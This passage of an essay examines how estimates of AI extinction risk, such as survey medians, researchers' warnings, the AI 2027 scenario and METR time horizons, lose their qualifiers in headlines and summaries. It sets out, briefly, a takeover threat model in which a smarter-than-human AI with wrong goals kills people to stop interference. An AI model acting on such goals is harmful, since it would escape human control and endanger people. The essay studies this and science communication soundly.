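- Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* described a 5% chance that AI "will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity". The question about control had a median of 10%.
- The Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024) made the risk conditional on AI becoming smarter than humans. The question had no such condition, so someone who doubted that this would ever happen could have allowed for that doubt in the answer.

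Specialists make such mistakes too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that the 2023 respondents put the full automation of labour more than 69 years later than "high-level machine intelligence". It defines the latter as AI that can do most human professions as well as a typical person, but that definition comes from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. AI Impacts asked about machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. Under that definition the long gap is puzzling and a reason to doubt how carefully people answered, but the older definition makes it look sensible, since most professions are easier to automate than all of them.

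### The newest survey

AI Impacts carried out its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses (10%) and analysed 1,580 of them. The median answer to the general question had risen from 5% to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave 10% or more.

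So the slogan is closer to the truth now than when people began to repeat it. It still needs "at least", and it still needs the words about disempowerment. Portfolio fits both into one sentence, writing that half of AI researchers put the chance of human extinction or loss of power at 10% or more. This is hardly longer than the slogan, so lack of space doesn't explain why the slogan is less accurate. (Portfolio also writes "AI researchers" where "respondents" would be safer, but the article explains the sample. AI Impacts thinks it includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues it draws on.)

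No single number can show how much respondents disagree. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania reports that a quarter of respondents put the chance at 1% or less and a quarter put it at 25% or more, and he concludes that "the field can't agree on anything". One of his readers replied that chances of 2% and 17% call for much the same policy, because either is far too high. That is a good reply for deciding whether to act at all, but it is less helpful for deciding how much to give up, since a sacrifice that is too large at 1% might be worth making at 25%.

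The respondents were also divided over what pace of AI progress in the next five years would make them most optimistic, with 34% choosing a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. More of them thought the spread of false information warranted substantial or extreme concern (83%) than thought the same of powerful AI with badly set goals (46%).

Sceptics can misuse statistics too. In a different survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. Someone could shorten this to "only 3% of AI researchers worry about extinction", but as Portfolio points out, a person can consider a disaster quite possible and still worry more about other things from day to day. The survey also had a response rate of 4%, according to AI Impacts.

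### "By the end of the decade"

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and explained why on X. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes much of his post. He wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He was reporting other people's beliefs. His statement gives a date but no probability, and "could" is compatible with a chance of one in a thousand or nine in ten.

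NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* links to an article whose headline attributes to Coxon the claim that "AI Could Kill Us All By End Of Decade". He evidently takes the danger seriously himself, but the headline leaves out that he was reporting his colleagues' views. Readers who see only the headline get one man's prediction and have no reason to ask how many colleagues he meant or how he knows.

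In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, the physicist Edwar Davila Montenegro (2026) worried that people would drop "could" and repeat the warning as a date. He explains that predicting human extinction by 2030 involves more than predicting dangerous abilities by that year. It also involves predicting that companies will release the systems, that the safeguards will fail and that everyone will die by then, and each of these claims needs its own argument.

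The headlines quoted here all kept "could" or a percentage, but changes to dates were less obvious. The clearest example is an estimate by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. He replied to Coxon that he personally put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". The body of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports this correctly, but the summary at the top gives the estimate as more than 10% "this decade" and attributes it to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic".

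The summary attributes Hubinger's estimate to several researchers and shortens its period from ten years to little more than four. If the risk were the same every year, which Hubinger didn't claim, a 10% chance over ten years would be only a little over 4% by the end of 2030. The summary may simply have combined Hubinger's number with Coxon's date.

The CBS News headline *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* leaves out the time period. The headline of Chivers (2026), *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, refers to extinction, but the researcher quoted directly below it spoke of an "irreversible loss of control", which people might survive.

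Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* is more careful than most retellings. It explains that the estimate is Hubinger's own, not Anthropic's, and that he considers the risk from current models low. But the phrase it puts in quotation marks, "greater than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans", merges two of his sentences. Read literally, this is the chance that AI will be able to kill everyone, which is a much weaker claim than a 10% chance that it will do so.

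Scribner (2026) included a condition even in the headline of *Here's how AI could kill us all*, which continues "(if the worst fears come true)".

Coxon's post prompted other people to give numbers, and journalists often listed them together. The table shows how little these numbers have in common. The middle two rows come from Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), and the last comes from International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

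| Speaker | Chance of extinction | Period | Condition or qualifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% | Ten years | Worried about future superintelligence, not current models |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | None given | None given |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Reportedly 70% | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |
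| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" | Ten years | "Nobody knows how to estimate it" |

Williams's 70% applies only if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown. He could think that condition fairly unlikely, so he may not be more pessimistic than Irving. Hinton accepted a number that someone else proposed, and added that nobody knows how to calculate one. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports his remark as "there is a 10 per cent chance".

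NDTV then cites a second 10% figure, from an MIT AI Risk Initiative survey of more than 270 experts, for the chance of catastrophic harm within five years without further safeguards. Here, catastrophic harm means more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A severe enough cyberattack could qualify without killing anyone, so the two 10% figures describe very different risks.

Some critics would rather have no numbers. The newsletter Big Technology calls the risk "completely unquantifiable" and argues that a percentage makes guesswork look like mathematics. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute similarly objects that people must be able to prove or disprove a scientific claim. Both are right that nobody has calculated these figures from data. But the alternative is a word like "could",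 which hides disagreement about how likely the outcome is. Readers can tell from Hubinger's 10% that he expects humanity to survive the decade, but they can't tell that from "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans".

### A scenario named after a year

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In the story, an AI company automates its programming and then its research during 2027, and has superintelligence by the end of the year. In one ending, people slow down and keep control. In the other, AI wipes out humanity, but in 2030 rather than 2027.

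*AI 2027* names the year in which its authors thought the AI it describes was most likely to arrive. They later explained that 2027 had been their mode, and that their medians, the years by which they thought its arrival more likely than not, were somewhat later. The median of the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, was 2028. A forecaster who gives 2027 a 20% chance and every other year less can still think it will probably take longer. But the title gives only one year, so it looks like a prediction that the AI will arrive in 2027.

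In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that progress was somewhat slower than in the *AI 2027* scenario, and that he now said "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". The following January, the Guardian reported a revised forecast under the headline *Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The forecast covered when AI would write code by itself and become superintelligent, but, as the article mentioned, it gave no date for the destruction of humanity. The article gave 2034 for superintelligence. A reader who compared this with the scenario's title would see a delay of seven years, although part of that gap already existed when the scenario was published. Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland complained of substantial errors in the coverage.

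The group's titles have not become more cautious. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites the group's November 2026 update, *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. An intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster, is a different event from extinction. But a reader who remembers the scenario mainly for its ending could easily think the new title confirms a date for extinction.

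### Sixteen hours, half the time

METR measures AI agents by a "time horizon". It times skilled people on a set of tasks, has the AI attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the AI's success rate to how long each task took the people. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the fitted success rate is 50%. In May 2026, METR estimated that this was at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The 80% time horizon was about 3 hours.

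It would be natural to shorten this to "Claude can do 16-hour tasks". "Can do" suggests success nearly every time, while the figure means failure on about half of such tasks. If a project had five of them in a row, each had to work and the agent got one attempt at each, the chance of finishing would be about 3%. The opposite summary, "it fails half the time", is just as misleading, because the agent does much better on shorter tasks. With the two published figures, METR's type of curve is roughly

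P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / 16)^0.83),

where t is the time in hours that the task takes a person. This gives about 91% for one-hour tasks and 64% for eight-hour ones.

The sixteen hours are also a person's working time, not the AI's. Davila Montenegro stresses that the number doesn't show how long an agent can work reliably by itself in any setting, and that most of the tasks come from software. A job that takes an accountant or a nurse two days may be much harder or much easier for the AI. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so "at least" is an important part of the result. Dropping it makes the system sound weaker than it may be, while "can do" makes it sound more dependable.

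### How the changes build up

*The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (2015), by Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, tested how messages about triclosan, an antibacterial chemical, change in retelling. In each chain of ten people, the first read articles about triclosan's benefits and harms and described it to the second, who described it to the third, and so on. The messages became shorter and less accurate, and messages from different chains grew less alike. Impressions of how dangerous triclosan was survived better than the facts, because people adjusted the message to fit what they already thought.

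If the same happens with AI, worried people will tend to repeat Hinton's 10% and sceptics will tend to repeat his "nobody knows", and both will be quoting him correctly. This would also explain why the errors about AI go in both directions, which a preference for alarming news alone would not explain.

Exaggeration often begins in the press release. In a 2014 BMJ study of health-related science news, Sumner and colleagues compared 462 press releases from leading British universities with the research papers behind them and the resulting news stories. About 40% of the releases gave readers more direct advice than the paper did, and 33% made stronger claims about cause and effect. When a release exaggerated a causal claim, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when it did not. The study was observational, so it can't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news.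 Sumner and colleagues also found little evidence that exaggeration won a study more coverage, so an accurate press release may get just as much.

Coxon and Hubinger posted their September 2026 warnings on X, where reporters could quote them directly. That probably helps explain why the coverage so often kept the word "could". Qualifiers were lost where an editor had to write something new, such as a headline or a summary.

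AI systems write more and more of these summaries. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts. They looked for conclusions broader than the original, such as a finding about the participants in one trial restated as a finding about patients in general. Several models did this in 26–73% of cases, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in those by human writers. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones. But the newest models tested date from early 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about the systems people use now.

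Language models also give the well-known 10% figure. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports 3,220 valid answers from a large set of models asked AI Impacts' general question in November 2026. The median was 10%, the same as in the newest survey of researchers, but the answers varied far less. The models may have learned the figure from the many texts that mention it, although the agreement alone doesn't prove this. Whatever the cause, someone who gets 10% from several chatbots has not consulted several independent experts, and sees little of the disagreement among human researchers, whose answers run from 1% or less to 25% or more.

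### Whether stating uncertainty costs trust

People may leave out ranges and conditions because they expect that admitting doubt will lose the audience's trust. Van der Bles and colleagues tested whether it does in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), using five experiments with 5,780 participants. Some people read a single figure, such as one for unemployment or migration. Others read the same figure with a numerical range or a sentence saying it was uncertain. One experiment ran on the BBC News website, with real readers of a news story.

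Participants noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly. Most of that drop came from verbal statements of uncertainty, while numerical ranges had little or no effect. This is a reason to report a survey like AI Impacts' as "the middle half of answers ran from 1% to 25%" rather than "experts are very uncertain", and the range is also more informative.

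The comparison is limited because unemployment is a present fact that statisticians measure with a known margin of error, and the ranges in the experiments were narrow. A range from 1% to 25% for the end of humanity is so wide that some readers may decide, like Hanania, that the experts don't know. Trust in the number might then fall much further than it did for unemployment. For a forecast, that could even be the right response, because the single figure had made the experts seem surer than they were.

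## How to judge whether a simplification is faithful

A short version of an argument is faithful if it leaves its audience with no false belief about what someone is claiming, how firmly, and on what conditions. It can still leave out a great deal. Telling people only that some researchers worry about losing control of AI is faithful, even though it teaches them very little.

People disagree about whether communicators must always meet this standard. Climate scientists were arguing about it long before AI risk was in the news, and some philosophers think false or incomplete accounts can serve people better.

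### Being effective and being honest

The climate scientist Stephen Schneider described the problem in a 1989 interview with *Discover* magazine. He said that scientists had to tell the whole truth, with "all the doubts, the caveats, the ifs, ands, and buts". As human beings, they also wanted to reduce the risk of disastrous climate change, and for that they needed public support, which meant a lot of media coverage. "So we have to offer up scary scenarios," he said, along with simplified, dramatic statements and little mention of doubt. He called this a "double ethical bind" that no formula could solve. Each scientist had to find the right balance between being effective and being honest, and he added, "I hope that means being both."

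Critics often quoted the part about scary scenarios and left out the last line, which made a remark about how hard it is to be honest in a short space read as a recommendation to be dishonest. In March 1996 Julian Simon, who thought environmental fears overblown, went further in *APS News*, a physics newsletter. He attributed to Schneider a sentence about "stretching the truth" that Schneider had never said. Schneider replied that he had been complaining about soundbites and had long campaigned against exaggeration. Times Higher Education's *No grey areas in a green's world* reports that he meant the passage as a tongue-in-cheek caricature of dealing with the media.

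The remark was easy to misuse because "I hope that means being both" expresses a wish without explaining how to achieve it. Schneider gave more practical advice in his reply. He recommended metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and a range of texts from editorials to books, so that anyone who wants the caveats can find them. He also wanted scientists to separate "what can happen" and "what are the odds" from "what to do", which depends on values.

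His favourite metaphor was a pair of loaded dice. Greenhouse gases load the dice towards hot summers, but it takes a long series of rolls, not just one, to prove that they are loaded. The metaphor takes a few seconds to say and conveys the uncertainty.

The climate scientist Judith Curry (2011), in *Stephen Schneider and the “Double Ethical Bind” of Climate Change Communication*, objects that the bind arises only for scientists who try to influence the public and policy, not for those who just explain their latest finding. She is partly right, because the scientists Schneider describes want governments to act and so need a lot of coverage. But a scientist with no cause who gets two minutes on the radio still has to choose which caveats to drop. Advocates are also tempted to drop the ones that weaken their case.

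Schneider's range of texts also has a weakness, because it helps only the people who go on to the longer ones. Collier made the same complaint about how much Yudkowsky and Soares left to their website.

### Useful falsehoods

The image of the atmosphere rolling loaded dice is literally false, but the philosopher Catherine Elgin thinks such falsehoods can be a proper part of understanding. In *True Enough*, Elgin (2004) uses the term "felicitous falsehoods" for models, idealisations and thought experiments that depart from the facts but draw attention to features they share with them. A review of her later book of the same name in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of astronomers who treat planets as points with mass but no size. A planet's size hardly affects its orbit, so ignoring it makes it easier to see what does.

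On this view, a story about paperclips can be faithful even though nobody expects a paperclip disaster. It isolates one real feature of goal-directed systems, which is that almost any goal gives them a use for more resources.

Nawar (2019), in *Veritism refuted*, replies that people who regard truth as the aim of inquiry have several plausible ways to account for useful falsehoods. One possible account is that astronomers who treat a planet as a point understand something true, that the planet moves almost exactly as a point would, and use the falsehood only for convenience.

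Astronomers who model planets as points know that planets have a size, and would never use that model to plan a landing. Newspaper readers often lack comparable knowledge about AI, so a writer who uses a helpful falsehood also has to explain its limits.

### When openness misleads

Stephen John, another philosopher, is concerned with audiences who have mistaken ideas about science itself. In 2018 John, in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication*, denied that scientists have any basic duty to be sincere, open or honest. Figdor (2023), in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*, sets out his reasoning before criticising it. When people learn from a body such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), they rely on two premises:

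1. The panel makes a claim because the claim meets scientific standards.
2. Claims that meet those standards deserve belief.

A new theory often needs stubborn defenders until there is enough evidence for it, but many people also think that good scientists are never dogmatic. If they see scientists being stubborn, they may give up the first premise although nothing has gone wrong. They may also take an admission of uncertainty as a sign of incompetence. John concludes that a falsely precise figure can sometimes lead people to a true belief they would not have reached if scientists had been strictly honest. He still treats honesty as the default, and he rules out "wishful speaking", which by analogy with wishful thinking would mean asserting something because one wants people to believe it.

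*Lying increases trust in science* gives his worry some support. It argues that openness about good news raises trust and openness about bad news lowers it, but its favoured solution is to teach people that science is fallible.

Moore (2018) compares John's position to medical paternalism. In a survey published in 1961, about 90% of doctors said they would choose not to tell patients they had cancer. Some feared, without good evidence, that the patients would kill themselves. Moore argues that experts often distrust the public, and that this matters at least as much as the public's distrust of experts. Kelsall also rejects John's view in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*.

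Figdor objects that John assumes people already trust scientific institutions more than their rivals. In practice, the IPCC competes for belief with companies, campaigners and television channels. She argues that honesty and openness matter most for institutions that can't count on people to defer to them.

Her objection applies even more strongly to AI. The IPCC has an agreed body of findings, so a communicator who rounds off a figure may still lead people towards something experts have established. Researchers don't agree on how likely AI is to cause extinction, and the middle half of their answers ran from 1% to 25%. Anyone who hides that range is choosing a side. John is still right that audiences can misread disagreement, so a speaker who reports the range may also need to explain that experts can disagree without all of them just guessing.

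### Four questions for a reader

Schneider, Elgin and John disagree about what a communicator may say, but it is possible to find out what an audience has taken from a message. Someone who has written a short text about AI risk could show it to ten people outside the field and ask them four questions:

- What is the claim, who makes it, and what has to be true for it to apply?
- How would the harm happen?
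- What would count as evidence against the claim?
- Does the text imply this? (The writer adds a few statements that the original source denies or leaves open.)

The last question matters most for faithfulness, because a wrong answer means the reader has come away with a false belief. Asking it would have exposed the problem with the FrameWorks Institute's definition of AI, since some people seemed to infer from that definition that AI could not take over. Readers should be able to answer "the text doesn't tell me", because a good short text leaves many things open and a careful reader will notice.

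The question about mechanism tests more than faithfulness. "That bridge is unsafe" can be a faithful summary of an engineer's report even though it gives no reason. But a reader who can't describe how the harm would happen can only decide whether to trust the speaker, and usually can't answer the question about evidence either.

None of the four questions is about whether readers agree with the idea. A reader who answers them all correctly has understood it, even if they then call it absurd.

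### One sentence, rewritten

Jacob Coxon's resignation post contains a good test case. He wrote that "the people building AI" sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". His original sentence has 18 words. Here is a version with 22:

> Some AI developers fear that a smarter-than-human AI with the wrong goals could kill us all by 2030 to stop us interfering.

The mechanism comes from Big Technology, which says in plain words that the developers fear a smarter-than-human AI might come to see people as an obstacle to its goals. The table lists the answers a careful reader could get from each version.

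| Question | Coxon's sentence | Rewritten sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Who claims what, on what conditions? | AI's builders in general; no conditions | Some developers; the AI must be smarter than people and have the wrong goals |
| How would it happen? | No answer | The AI kills people who would otherwise get in its way |
| What would count against it? | Hard to tell, since "could" is compatible with almost anything | Signs that such an AI is far off, that developers can control its goals, or that people could stop it |
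| Does it imply that today's chatbots might do this? | A reader might think so | No |

Changing "the people building AI" to "some AI developers" weakens Coxon's claim. He knows his former colleagues and may be right about most of them, but nobody else can check that. Several developers have said publicly that they are worried, so readers can check the weaker claim. The last row matters because Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who gave a number in support of Coxon, considers the risk from current models low.

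The new sentence still has faults. The phrase "the wrong goals" may remind readers of the factory owner who words an order badly, but many specialists worry more about goals that nobody chose. The sentence also gives no probability. Adding Hubinger's "more than 10%" to it would repeat the mistake in the Los Angeles Times summary, so his estimate would need a separate sentence.

Coxon's version is also more gripping, and a campaigner might reasonably ask how many readers would stop reading because of the extra clauses. Only a test on readers could answer that or confirm the guesses in the table.

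### A card that summarises a report

Some researchers have tried to design short formats that stay balanced. In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) wanted to summarise long reports on the risks and benefits of particular AI products so that people without technical expertise could follow them. They held three focus groups with 12 people in total, including developers, legal compliance experts and members of the public, and asked them to sketch their own card.

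The top of the finished card shows the product's purpose and its risk level under European Union law. The middle covers the product's benefits, each risk alongside a measure against it, and the data and models the product uses. The bottom lists the ways to complain. A QR code links to the full report, so the card itself provides Schneider's range of texts.

The researchers then tested the card on 235 people in the United States. Each participant read a card about one imaginary supermarket system and a report about another. One system recognised customers' faces at the checkout and the other read number plates in the car park. After reading each one, participants wrote an email for or against the system. Two of the researchers scored the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which format the writer had read.

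| Group | People | Email score, report | Email score, card | Time, report | Time, card | Preferred the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 65 | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s | 58% |
| Compliance experts | 65 | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s | 58% |
| Public | 105 | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s | 70% |

A gain of more than a point on a five-point scale, in less time, is large, and experts gained at least as much as the public. But the scoring probably favoured the card. To get full marks, an email needed arguments about risks, data, benefits and safety measures, and the card has a labelled box for each, so a writer could do well by going through the boxes in turn. Accuracy was not among the five scoring criteria, so the scores don't show whether people had understood what they repeated. One developer found the card a little simple and suspected that "there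 may be something missing in the big picture".

### Warnings about a health chatbot

Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested something closer to a warning. They showed 500 American adults the same five conversations between a user and a chatbot, on subjects such as diabetes and loneliness. One group of 116 saw only the usual small print, "AI can make mistakes". The other 384 first read a series of cards about the risks of language models, each with an example of a bad answer and an explanation of what was wrong with it. Some read about general risks and others about health risks, and half of the versions of each also had cards on how language models work and why that leads to errors.

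The cards lowered trust in chatbots for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 out of 5, and the cards about health lowered it more than the general ones. The cards did not make people more confident about when to use a chatbot, though the researchers had hoped they would. Average confidence was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without, a difference that could easily be chance. Many participants wrote that they should check important information, but few wrote what they would check or how.

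Explaining the mechanism made no statistically significant difference to trust or to confidence. That might seem to count against asking readers how a harm would happen. However, the researchers didn't test whether people had understood the explanation, and they had kept much of the wording of academic lists of risks, which they admit may have been hard to follow. Confidence did rise among participants who already knew more about AI, so some background knowledge may be necessary to make use of a warning. (The measure of knowledge had only two questions, and this was one of ten exploratory comparisons.)

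Some participants also drew conclusions that the cards didn't support. One read an example in which the chatbot mentioned a user's age and inferred that "it's collecting data unknowingly". Another took an example about privacy to mean that the chatbot could get hold of a real person's medical records. Both had read a short, concrete and carefully sourced message, and a question about unsupported inferences would have caught the mistakes.

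### What carries over to disputed risks

The supermarket card summarises a report whose contents the reader can take as settled: what data the checkout uses, how accurate it is, and which legal class it belongs to. A card about extinction would have no such report to summarise. Its designer would have to write "high" or "low" in the box for risk, and specialists disagree about which is right. The measures against each risk would be just as contentious, since nobody knows whether present methods of controlling AI will work on much more capable systems.

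The chatbot experiment has a similar limit. Its participants could see what was wrong with a bad answer and decide to ask a doctor instead. Nobody can show an example of humanity losing control, and an ordinary reader has no equally simple way to respond to that risk.

Some of the design would still be useful. A card could put each disputed claim next to the main objection to it, as Bogucka and colleagues put risks next to safety measures, and link to a longer account by each side. Neither experiment can show whether readers would then give better answers to the four questions.

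### Whether warnings sell the product

Even a faithful warning can fail if listeners suspect the speaker's motives. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, published in *Fortune*, Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, argues that warnings of extinction also advertise the technology's power. An AI capable of ending civilisation, he jokes, "can surely handle some work emails on your behalf." He points out that OpenAI and Anthropic both hope to sell shares to the public and need investors to believe that they have the most powerful technology in history.

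Coxon insisted that his post was not a marketing stunt. Serazio replies that a warning can be sincere and still help to sell the product. Serazio doesn't claim that the warnings are false, or even that anyone intends them as advertising.

Big Technology replies that this would be terrible marketing. AI is already unpopular in the United States, and politicians have used the warnings to call for hearings and pauses. Delays would cut revenue when the companies have to grow quickly to justify their valuations. The newsletter says speaking out can be good marketing for the people who do it, since it may lead to book deals and jobs with campaign groups, but adds that this doesn't make them wrong.

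The two sides are partly answering different questions. Serazio describes how a warning makes the technology look, while Big Technology weighs how it affects the company. A warning could make AI seem more impressive and still cost its makers money. Neither offers the figures on customers or investors needed to settle the matter. Neither argument bears on whether AI is dangerous, which depends on whether the premises are true, regardless of who gains from repeating them.

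The wording may also affect how well a warning advertises AI. Serazio's joke about emails works because "could kill us all" conveys only that the AI is powerful. The rewritten sentence is a worse advertisement because it mentions an AI with the wrong goals, and few people would want to hand their emails to a system that its own developers fear they can't control.

### Warnings that seem to fail

Serazio begins his article by describing AI running out of control and experts demanding a pause, then reveals that he is describing March 2023. This doesn't show that the experts were wrong then, though many readers will conclude that they were and that they are probably wrong now. The 2023 open letter warned of "profound risks" and, in the lines he quotes, set no date by which they would appear. Three and a half years without them would therefore not refute it, but a reader who remembers only the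 alarm can't know this.

Stanford University quotes Schneider in 2001 as saying that advocacy "is not cost free", because politicians assume that a scientist who argues for a policy is hiding the evidence against it, as they would themselves. Shortly before his death in 2010, in a televised discussion that Curry quotes, he met a sceptic who was suspicious because he had never heard a climate scientist contradict environmentalists who exaggerated. "I would like to hear people in your business admit some doubt," the man said. Schneider answered that he had been doing so for 40 years. The man had evidently not heard him, and judged climate scientists partly by what their allies had said.

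The chatbot experiment provides more direct evidence about warnings that look exaggerated. Some participants doubted examples that didn't match their own experience. "This AI gives substantially worse responses than any I have used," one wrote. Someone whose chatbot can't count the letters in a word may similarly doubt a warning that AI might kill everyone. This is a reason to make clear that the warning is about future systems.

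Cautious wording doesn't guarantee a fair hearing, however, even from experts. Parra-Orlandoni (2026), in *On Danger, Risk, and the Space Between*, recalls that the economist Raghuram Rajan told central bankers in 2005 that financial innovation had made a "catastrophic meltdown" more likely, though the chance was still small. His audience largely dismissed him, three years before the banking system nearly collapsed. Parra-Orlandoni suspects that they heard only the words "catastrophic meltdown".

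These are anecdotes and a handful of comments. They make a loss of trust plausible but don't measure how large it is or how long it lasts after a warning fails.

If a forecaster correctly gives ten separate dangers a 10% chance each, about nine of them will not happen. Most good warnings of this kind will therefore look like false alarms afterwards. If Hubinger's estimate is sound, the most likely result is that everyone is still alive in 2036 and many people think he was wrong.

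If humanity survives, a speaker who warned of a 10% chance of extinction can truthfully say that survival was always more likely. A sceptic could fairly object that no outcome would prove such a forecast wrong. Anyone can check a rain forecaster by counting how often it rained on the days given a 10% chance, but no such count is possible for extinction. To let people check the warning, the speaker has to name something they can observe sooner, such as whether developers learn to control the goals of the systems they are already building.
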